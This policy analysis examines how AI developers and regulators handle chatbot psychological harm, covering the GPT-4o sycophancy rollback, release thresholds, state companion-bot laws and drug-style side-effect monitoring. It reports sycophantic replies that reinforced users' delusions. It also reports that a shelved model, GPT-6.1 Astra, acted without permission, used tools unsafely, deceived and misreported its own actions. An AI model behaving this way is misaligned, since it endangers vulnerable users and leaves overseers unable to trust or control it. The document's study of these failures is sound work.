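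About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the rates OpenAI estimated six months later already applied, about 350,000 of these users would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 750,000 would have shown signs of suicidal planning. These figures are only a guide to scale. The update was fully available for about three days, and OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

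OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, in three or four days, but the fault was easy to see, and users were sharing absurd examples within hours of getting it. The version OpenAI restored was still GPT-4o, and Allan Brooks had his three weeks of conversations about a new kind of mathematics in May, after the rollback. A milder tendency to agree, which users did not post about, could evidently still sustain a false belief for weeks.

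### What an escalation process would have changed

If the Preparedness Framework had already covered psychological harm in April 2025, OpenAI might still not have assessed the update, because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it. A rule that depended on the developer's expectations would probably not have triggered an assessment, but a rule that applied to any change in the reward signals would have, because OpenAI knew it had added a signal.

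The main benefit would have come earlier, from having to build a test. OpenAI can't set a threshold for a harm it can't measure, and a test in which the model talks to users with false beliefs would have been a natural choice. That test would very likely have detected the update's sycophancy, since ordinary users noticed it within a weekend.

An escalation process would also have given the testers somewhere to take their concerns. The Safety Advisory Group could have asked for a deeper study, perhaps a week of long conversations with simulated users. The delay would have done little harm, since the existing version of GPT-4o was working and no user urgently needed the update.

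It is less certain that OpenAI would have decided differently. Most of the evidence before the Safety Advisory Group would have looked good, and leaders who trusted the A/B test in an ordinary launch review could have trusted it in a formal one. The outcome depends more on whether an unexplained warning is enough to delay a release or the people raising it have to show that it is serious. In May 2025, OpenAI moved this burden of proof in the right direction by committing to block launches on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

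*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues for starting even earlier, when a system is being designed. It argues that AI developers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power but use it too narrowly, to show that a finished model passed its tests. In those industries, a safety case covers a system from design until it goes out of service. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

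Their paper is about weapons and deceptive models, but the point applies well to the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's main reward signal was limiting sycophancy, though apparently nobody had listed it as a safeguard. If a safety case had listed it, the team that added the thumbs-up signal would have had to explain what would limit sycophancy after the change, and could have done so before anyone used the update.

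### Thresholds for what a model tends to do

Most frameworks base these decisions on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among their shared features, commitments to halt development if "capabilities of concern" emerge before safeguards are ready, and to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities. This makes sense for weapons risks, where the developer needs to know the most an attacker could get the model to do.

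For psychological harm, a threshold based on ability would not distinguish GPT-4o from much safer models, since almost any model can agree with a delusion. A useful threshold has to be a rate, such as no more than one dangerous reply per 1,000 conversations with a user in crisis.

Even a low failure rate allows many failures when a chatbot has millions of users. About 1.8 million ChatGPT users may show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If each had one such conversation, a limit of one in 1,000 would allow 1,800 conversations with a dangerous reply every week. A developer that met this limit would have kept failures to a level it chose in advance, but it could not claim that its model was harmless.

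A developer could instead require each model to be no worse than the one it replaces. The developer would need about 23,500 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one failure per 1,000 conversations to two. Simulated users can produce that many, but clinicians could read only a sample.

A rule that only compares each model with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If each of ten releases were 10% worse than the last, every change might be too small to detect, but the final model would fail about 2.6 times as often as the original (1.1^10). A model could also pass because its predecessor was bad. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 would have looked good next to the failed update. The rule therefore also needs a fixed limit on how often a model can fail.

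Some of OpenAI's decisions about using a model already depend on how it behaves. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a model that behaves badly enough cannot be used even by the company's own staff. OpenAI also strengthened its alignment thresholds after its models broke into Hugging Face. Developers can evidently set thresholds for how a model tends to behave. For psychological harm, it is harder to know whether a test score predicts injury to real people.

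### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest evidence that a model's behaviour can stop its release is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company confirmed on 28 September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and that it was expected to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

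The model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that it did poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well it sticks to what people want from it. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that OpenAI found what it considered high levels of deception, and that in some cases the model did not accurately report what it had done.

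On the eve of its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of how the model tended to behave. None of the reported faults was a new ability. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy (Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

The decision is weaker evidence about psychological harm. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is alarming partly because Astra models are so capable. GPT-6 Astra had already met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so disobedience in its successor could have contributed to a catastrophe. A model that is too affectionate with lonely users does not raise that fear. OpenAI's decision on the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol better shows how the company treats distressed users.

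| Model | Tests before release | Trial with users | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good, but none for sycophancy; some testers uneasy | Users liked it | Released, then withdrawn within days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol update, August 2026 | Unacceptable self-harm replies rose from 3.3% to 9.9% | No such rise | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse than its predecessor on alignment and on asking permission | None reported | Not released |

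As in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after a warning before launch and a reassuring trial with users. It had better reasons this time, because the 2025 trial measured whether people liked the model, whereas in August 2026 OpenAI looked for bad replies and found no increase. But the company had promised to block launches based on imperfect measurements even when A/B tests looked good, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed a statistically significant decline on a test about suicide and self-harm.

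OpenAI did not clearly break its promise, because it had never said how large a decline would block a launch. A threshold published in advance would have made it clear whether the company kept its promise and let outsiders check.

### What is new since 2021

Psychological harm seems at first to fail OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which compares a risk with what was possible using the tools of 2021. That year, Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika chatbot about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. People were already falling in love with companion apps, and anyone looking for encouragement to harm themselves could find it on internet forums.

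But a harm can also be net new because its scale is much larger, and on that reading delusional spirals have the strongest case for being net new. The tools of 2021 were poorly suited to developing a person's private theory over several weeks. Today's chatbots remember the theory and add to it, and more than a billion people have access to them. Emotional reliance has the weakest case because Replika already offered an affectionate companion in 2021, although far fewer people used it.

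Scale alone doesn't settle the question, since some of these people might have found a forum, a cult or a conspiracy theory instead. In biology, researchers can compare novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet. A similar experiment could give healthy volunteers a harmless false belief, such as a mistaken solution to a puzzle, then have some discuss it with a chatbot and others use a search engine. If the chatbot group held the belief more firmly after a week, that would be evidence of a new effect. The experiment would provide little evidence about psychosis, but it would be ethical and would test whether chatbots reinforce false beliefs, a claim that now rests mostly on chat logs.

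The criterion also uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so a new model could carry a risk that did not exist then and still be much safer than the model people are using today. GPT-5.4, for instance, endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o in DelusionEval. The net new criterion can help OpenAI decide whether to track psychological harm, but it is a bad guide to whether to release a particular model.

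### When holding back a model would not help

Refusing to release a new model leaves people with the old one. Suppose a developer allows dangerous replies in at most 1% of crisis conversations, and the new model gives them in 2% and the current model in 5%. A strict rule would block the new model even though it gives fewer dangerous replies. This problem rarely arises with biological weapons, because the older model usually has less of the relevant knowledge.

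The first version of GPT-5, released in August 2025, did badly on a mental health test that OpenAI built later. If the test had existed then and OpenAI had blocked the release because of the result, ChatGPT's users would have stayed with GPT-4o, the model at issue in the California lawsuits. A sensible rule would let a safer model replace a more dangerous one, and then require the developer to fix any remaining problems by a set date.

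The fault may also appear long after the model's first release. GPT-4o went through its launch tests in May 2024, almost a year before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so a process that examined only new models would not have covered that update. Both full inclusion and a lower tier have this problem unless the developer repeats the tests whenever it changes how a model behaves.

Sometimes a feature causes the harm. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain and colleagues later found that memory had a large effect in some models and none in others. A developer could therefore approve a model after testing it without memory, then turn memory on and change how the model treats its most frequent users. The developer could instead release the model and delay memory, which would cost less than delaying both.

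OpenAI seems to have considered these harms in a release decision at least once. According to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), the company indefinitely postponed an erotic version of ChatGPT in March 2026. Staff had raised concerns about safety and mental health, and the company's age-checking system made too many mistakes. But investors were also unhappy and OpenAI was moving away from risky consumer products, so it is unclear whether the mental health concerns alone would have been enough to delay the release.

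A release rule can do least about harm from companion apps. Their makers choose the character, the marketing and the messages that urge people to stay, and they may build on a model that behaves well as an ordinary assistant. The model's developer could refuse to supply such an app, but it would have to do so through its terms of use rather than a release decision. Withholding the model to change one app would deny it to everyone else too.

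### Whether inclusion would distract from mass-casualty risks

Some people who worry about pandemics and cyberattacks object to full inclusion on practical grounds. They argue that the frameworks work, to the extent they do, because a small group of senior people takes a few warnings very seriously. If that group also had to consider every change in a chatbot's warmth, it would have less time for weapons risks and might get used to approving models despite warnings.

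The size of this problem depends on the false alarm rate. If a developer released 20 updates a year and tested each for four kinds of psychological harm, it would run 80 tests. Senior staff would face about four unnecessary reviews a year at a false alarm rate of 5%, and fewer than one at 1%. Either workload seems manageable, though staff would also have to review alarms that turn out to be true but minor. Much of the preparatory work would fall to clinicians and product researchers rather than to the people who study viruses.

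Senior attention is scarcer, and in August 2026 two safety problems competed for it at OpenAI. The company was pausing training because Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The GPT-5.6 Sol update, which had a worse self-harm score, came out the same month.

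Nothing published connects the two decisions. Supporters of a narrow framework could still cite that month as a reason to keep the leadership's agenda short. Supporters of inclusion could reply that when something more dramatic happens, people will neglect a harm that has no formal place on the agenda. A lower tier would address much of this disagreement if a less senior group could stop a release and the leadership had to be involved only to overrule that group.

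The more ambitious reply to the dilution objection is that sycophancy is itself an alignment failure. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued this to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback, saying it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy, but the company trained the model on something slightly different and failed to notice before launch.

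Adler is right that the sycophancy was misalignment, but that alone doesn't justify covering it in a framework for catastrophes. A model that leaves work unfinished is also misaligned, since its developer wants it to finish, and no one would escalate that to a board committee. The amount of damage a fault could do also matters, so the case for covering sycophancy has to be based on the harm it may do to people.

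The idea that handling sycophancy prepares companies for larger failures has more practical value. In April 2025 OpenAI had to weigh a vague human impression against good metrics while under pressure to ship. A company could face the same choice with a far more dangerous model, and it would be better prepared if it had practised on a fault it could reverse in a day. That experience may have influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI has not linked the two.

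The GPT-4o release was practice for harder cases, in which the problem may be less visible. GPT-4o flattered people openly, and some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem even though they could not name it. They would have much less to notice in a model that misreports its own actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did.

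## Monitoring, duties and remedies outside the frameworks

Most protections for distressed users today come after a model's release. A chatbot's maker can detect a crisis during a conversation, change how the chatbot replies or alert a relative, and some American states now require some of these measures. They can also reach people whom a release decision can't help, such as users of a model released a year ago. Companies and regulators could also borrow the methods used to find side effects in drugs already on sale.

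### What companies do during a conversation

OpenAI scans ChatGPT messages for signs of distress, some less obvious than a mention of suicide. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) gives the example of a user who feels invincible after going without sleep, which can indicate mania. OpenAI also routes sensitive chats to safer versions of its models and suggests breaks during long sessions, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

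Other safeguards alert someone besides the user. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's and receive alerts about signs of acute distress. In February, OpenAI promised a similar feature for adults in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and the feature began to roll out in May.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the adult version. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then look at the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up and suggests checking in with the user, but gives no other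 details from the chat.

Trusted Contact covers only self-harm, so a growing delusion would not trigger an alert. It also works only if the user has someone to name and sets it up before the crisis. The user can remove the contact at any time. If Stein-Erik Soelberg had named his mother, he might well have removed her as his contact once he believed she was spying on him.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, describes a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. The estimate draws on signals such as conversation topics and the times of day when the account is active. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software has kept checking for new signals since an update on 30 October, and that an adult whom it wrongly classifies as under 18 can prove their age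 through an outside company.

The October update is mostly about violence towards other people. It will let ChatGPT end a chat when a user fixates on seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. That could protect some potential victims of deluded users, but it does little for a user who is suicidal or whose delusion is not violent.

Other companies have taken comparable steps. Anthropic limits Claude.ai to adults and directs users to crisis services when its software detects a risk of suicide. Google lets parents manage a child's access to Gemini. In November 2025, Character.AI went further and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

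Character.AI has since gone bankrupt. In October 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A buyer could likewise reverse any other safeguard that no law requires.

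### Whether these safeguards reduce harm

There is little evidence that measures outside the frameworks reduce harm to users, because the published results measure replies and alerts rather than what happens to users. For example, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its work with mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its own standards.

The most informative outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. Its staff tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, running the same ones before and after the teen version launched. They rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

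After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted. No alerts arrived when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play.

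Some results were worse after the launch, but the teen version may not be the reason. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.6 Sol that August, and the company's own tests found more unacceptable replies about self-harm. If the test accounts used that model, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact and the teen version gradually, so it could have compared users who had a feature with similar users who didn't have it yet. It doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

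More data may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly Community Safety Reports. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company has not committed to any particular statistics. OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September, but not how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters, so the number doesn't show whether the referrals were justified.

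### What American states require

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Companies must also have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help.

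New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Unlike most of the other laws, it has no additional protections for minors.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users, not just to the model's developer, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes. A company that runs a companion app on another company's model therefore has its own duties under the law, which the developer's safety framework could not impose.

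SB 243 also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 in damages, a court order and their legal fees, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. They do not have to wait for an official to act, but they need evidence of an injury and a violation. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled under SB 243. The better-known lawsuits by families rely mainly on product liability and negligence.

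From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention (Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025)). The reports will cover crisis referrals and companies' procedures for handling suicide and self-harm, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. A count of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that a company detects crises well, has many distressed users, or shows a hotline number to people who don't need one.

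The main weakness of these laws is that it is unclear whether they cover general assistants. Most apply to chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT can meet both conditions, but the Future of Privacy Forum expects it to remain unclear which general-purpose products SB 243 covers. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader wording that includes any chatbot that simulates human conversation. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products.

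Oregon's law comes closest to dealing with sustained interaction. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information, the company must have a further response based on good clinical practice. A simpler law might let a chatbot repeat the same hotline number for hours.

California added stronger rules for children in September 2026. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires a company to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The wider package of bills also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Before SB 1119 passed, an analysis for the California Legislature described yearly independent audits of the companies. If the final law kept these audits, outsiders will be able to check safeguards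 that companies now mostly assess themselves.

### Limits on AI therapy

At least eight states, including Illinois, Nevada and Utah, have laws specifically about chatbots that offer mental health care. Illinois has one of the strictest, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and records, but may not have it communicate with patients as a therapist without human review. Some AI therapy services responded by blocking users in Illinois, according to *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*, an Undark opinion article by two researchers at the institute Data & Society.

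The two researchers, Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo, support the law but point out that most people don't use AI in a clinic. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a panic attack at 2 a.m. has not signed up for therapy, so a ban on AI therapists may not cover the conversation. The ban could also push people from purpose-built apps, which have the best evidence of benefit, towards general assistants. Singh and Garofalo would apply basic duties to any chatbot in an emotionally sensitive conversation, whatever its maker calls it.

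### Federal and European rules

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that companies must answer such orders, but the FTC does not use the answers to enforce the law. Such orders usually lead to a staff report, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. The FTC's later subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI are a separate matter concerning safety incidents (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

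A letter from 42 state attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot replies may violate existing consumer protection and children's privacy laws, according to Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*. If courts agree, states could act against sycophancy in a general assistant without waiting for a new law on companion chatbots.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability because of age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers general assistants as well as companion apps, and it can apply even if the company didn't intend the distortion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

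The ban would still be hard to apply to sycophancy. A chronic psychotic illness could count as a disability, but grief and lack of sleep are not obviously covered, although they can make someone vulnerable for a few weeks. A regulator would also have to show that the chatbot exploited the vulnerability, which is harder than showing that it agreed with a delusion. The clearest European penalty against a companion app came under privacy law instead, when Italy fined Replika €5 million (Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

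| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | How it can be enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | Regular notice that the companion is an AI; a self-harm procedure | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | Anyone offering a companion chatbot | Notice, a self-harm procedure, protections for minors, yearly reports from July 2027 | Lawsuits by injured users |
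| Illinois therapy law | Anyone offering therapy | A licensed professional; no unreviewed therapeutic communication by AI | State regulators |
| FTC inquiry | Seven named companies | Answers about risks to children and how they make money from engagement | A court can compel answers |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU | No harmful exploitation of age, disability or social situation | National authorities, through fines |

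### How medicine finds side effects

Trials before a drug's approval usually involve a few thousand people at most, too few to reveal a rare side effect, so regulators keep collecting evidence after the drug goes on sale. Doctors and patients can report any illness they suspect a drug caused, without having to prove the link. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction generally has 15 days to report it.

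A pile of reports doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Analysts instead check whether one kind of illness makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug:

reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the illness ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it.

A common rule of thumb calls for a closer look if the ratio is at least two, there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can then use medical records to compare people who took the drug with similar people who didn't. Depending on the result, the regulator may change the warning label, restrict who can take the drug, order another trial or have the drug withdrawn.

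The same calculation would work for chatbots. Suppose a public body received 1,000 reports about one model, 60 of which described delusions, and 5,000 reports about other models, 100 of which described delusions. The ratio would be 6% ÷ 2%, or 3, which would justify an investigation. It would not establish that the model was at fault, since press coverage or a more vulnerable group of users could also raise it.

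### A chatbot equivalent

Companies, clinicians, users and families could all report suicides, suicide attempts, hospital admissions for psychosis or mania, and injuries to other people. They would need only a reasonable suspicion that the chatbot contributed, as companies already do under the EU Code of Practice. Each report would need the name and date of the model, because a company can change a chatbot overnight. It should also record whether memory was on and how much the person used the chatbot, and include the chat log if the user consents.

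The reports should go to a public body that can compare companies. A health agency would be a natural choice because it already has links to clinics. Singh and Garofalo also want companies to keep records of when their software detected a risk, what it did and where it failed, so that independent reviewers can find the gaps. These signals and responses are one way to connect such records to decisions:

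| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A death or hospital admission after a clearly dangerous reply | The company reviews the case and reports it within 15 days |
| A reporting ratio of at least 2, from three or more cases | The public body requests data, and outside clinicians read a sample of chats |
| A significant rise in dangerous replies after an update | The company restores the previous version while it investigates |
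| Dangerous replies still above a fixed limit after an attempted fix | The company withdraws the model, with notice and support for attached users |

This could work better than drug monitoring in one respect, because a chatbot company has a record of every reply, while a drug company can't watch what its product does inside each patient. Detecting a doubling in dangerous replies, from one to two per 1,000, would take about 23,500 crisis conversations. That is about 1.3% of the crisis conversations ChatGPT may have in a week, so OpenAI could detect the change within days. Software would have to grade most of the conversations, with clinicians checking a sample.

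Monitoring of this kind also creates a bad incentive, because a company that looks hard for harm will find more of it and appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Common definitions and outside audits would help, as would a rule that treats an implausibly low number of harm reports for a very popular chatbot as a reason to inspect its maker.

### The cost of detection

False alerts are a problem even when detection software is accurate. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion weekly users and 0.07% of them, or 700,000, show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 630,000 people correctly and about 10 million wrongly.

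- Correct alerts: 700,000 × 0.90 = 630,000
- False alerts: 999,300,000 × 0.01 = 9,993,000
- Share of alerts that are correct: 630,000 ÷ 10,623,000 = about 6%

The detector would also miss 70,000 people. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alert, one week's alerts would take about 885,000 hours to review, which is full-time work for about 22,000 people. Half the alerts would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,600 unaffected people.

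A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same accuracy, it would leave 567,000 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so 85% would be correct, but the number of people missed would rise to 133,000. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because both checks would misclassify some of the same messages, such as a novelist's draft in the voice of a paranoid narrator.

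Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alerts. That may be why the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers triggered alerts only on accounts with weeks of worrying conversations. But if a teenager opens a new account during a crisis, the software has no history to use.

Whether 6% is acceptable depends on what follows an alert. A more careful reply does little damage if the user is well, so software can make that change without human review. A message to a relative can embarrass someone or start a family argument, which justifies OpenAI's decision to have a person check first. Contacting the police needs much stronger evidence than either.

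Rijo describes a Brazilian case in which OpenAI passed information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man, a 36-year-old farmer, was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Police held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. The referral may have saved the child's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could show whether ChatGPT had encouraged him.

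### Privacy and autonomy

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, often because they expect no one to find out. If they think a stranger might read the conversation or call someone, some will stop mentioning suicide, and the chatbot won't be able to direct them to help. OpenAI's policy is to notify the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people, but to rely on crisis services and contacts chosen in advance for self-harm. That seems a reasonable policy for adults. Sam Altman has suggested that alerting the authorities may be reasonable when a minor expresses suicidal intent, according to ConsumerAffairs.

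Stored conversations also put users at risk after a crisis has passed. In November 2026, Character.AI planned to auction its platform and the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, scheduled for 1 December (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026)). Many of those users probably never considered that their chats could be sold in a bankruptcy.

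Singh and Garofalo want companies to delete sensitive chats by default and not to train models on high-risk conversations without explicit consent. This conflicts with side-effect monitoring, which needs records. As a workable compromise, companies could keep anonymous counts of alerts and dangerous replies, and retain full conversations only for serious cases, for a limited time and with consent where possible. The law could also bar a company's buyer from using those records for another purpose.

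Age checks involve a similar conflict. A company that demands identity documents learns more about every user, while one that estimates age from behaviour has to analyse what users do and will sometimes mistake adults for minors. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether safety and privacy must always be in tension. Adam's Law lets a company avoid checking ages by protecting everyone, but adults may then lose conversations they are entitled to have, for instance about their own suicidal past.

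A chatbot can respect a user's autonomy without agreeing with them. Adults have the right to hold strange beliefs and to refuse help, and a chatbot that declines to endorse a delusion doesn't take away either right. Contacting a relative without permission is a more serious intrusion. Trusted Contact avoids this by asking for permission in advance, much as some psychiatric patients agree while well on what others should do if they relapse. But an opt-in system will miss people who don't expect to become ill, including many who are about to have a first episode.

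### When a chatbot suddenly refuses

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) describes a user who felt that a chatbot had given them unconditional empathy until a safety warning interrupted the conversation, leaving them distressed and helpless. Ni and Yang argue that an abrupt refusal can feel like rejection at the moment a person most needs support, and may discourage them from seeking help again. They compare it to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbids.

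One proposed alternative is gradual. Before any crisis, the chatbot explains that it has limits. If the conversation becomes dangerous, it acknowledges the user's distress, explains in plain language which limit applies and says that the user has done nothing wrong. It then offers a choice of next steps, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline, and checks that the plan suits the user.

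Much of this is sensible, but the evidence offered is one anonymous social media post and an analogy with therapy. Some of the proposed wording could make emotional reliance worse. One sample reply includes the phrase "safe for both of us", which implies that the chatbot could be hurt too. In another, the chatbot looks forward to the user's return. If the user is in a delusional spiral, a warm and gradual ending might simply prolong the conversation.

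The better reply probably depends on the danger. If someone asks for a method of suicide, the chatbot should withhold it immediately but can keep talking about their distress and how to reach help. If a manic user has been developing a theory for nine hours, the chatbot should stop contributing to the theory and encourage sleep, even if the user feels rejected. A company could compare brief and gradual refusals by randomly assigning users to one or the other, then asking those who agree to a follow-up whether they contacted anyone and how they felt the next day.
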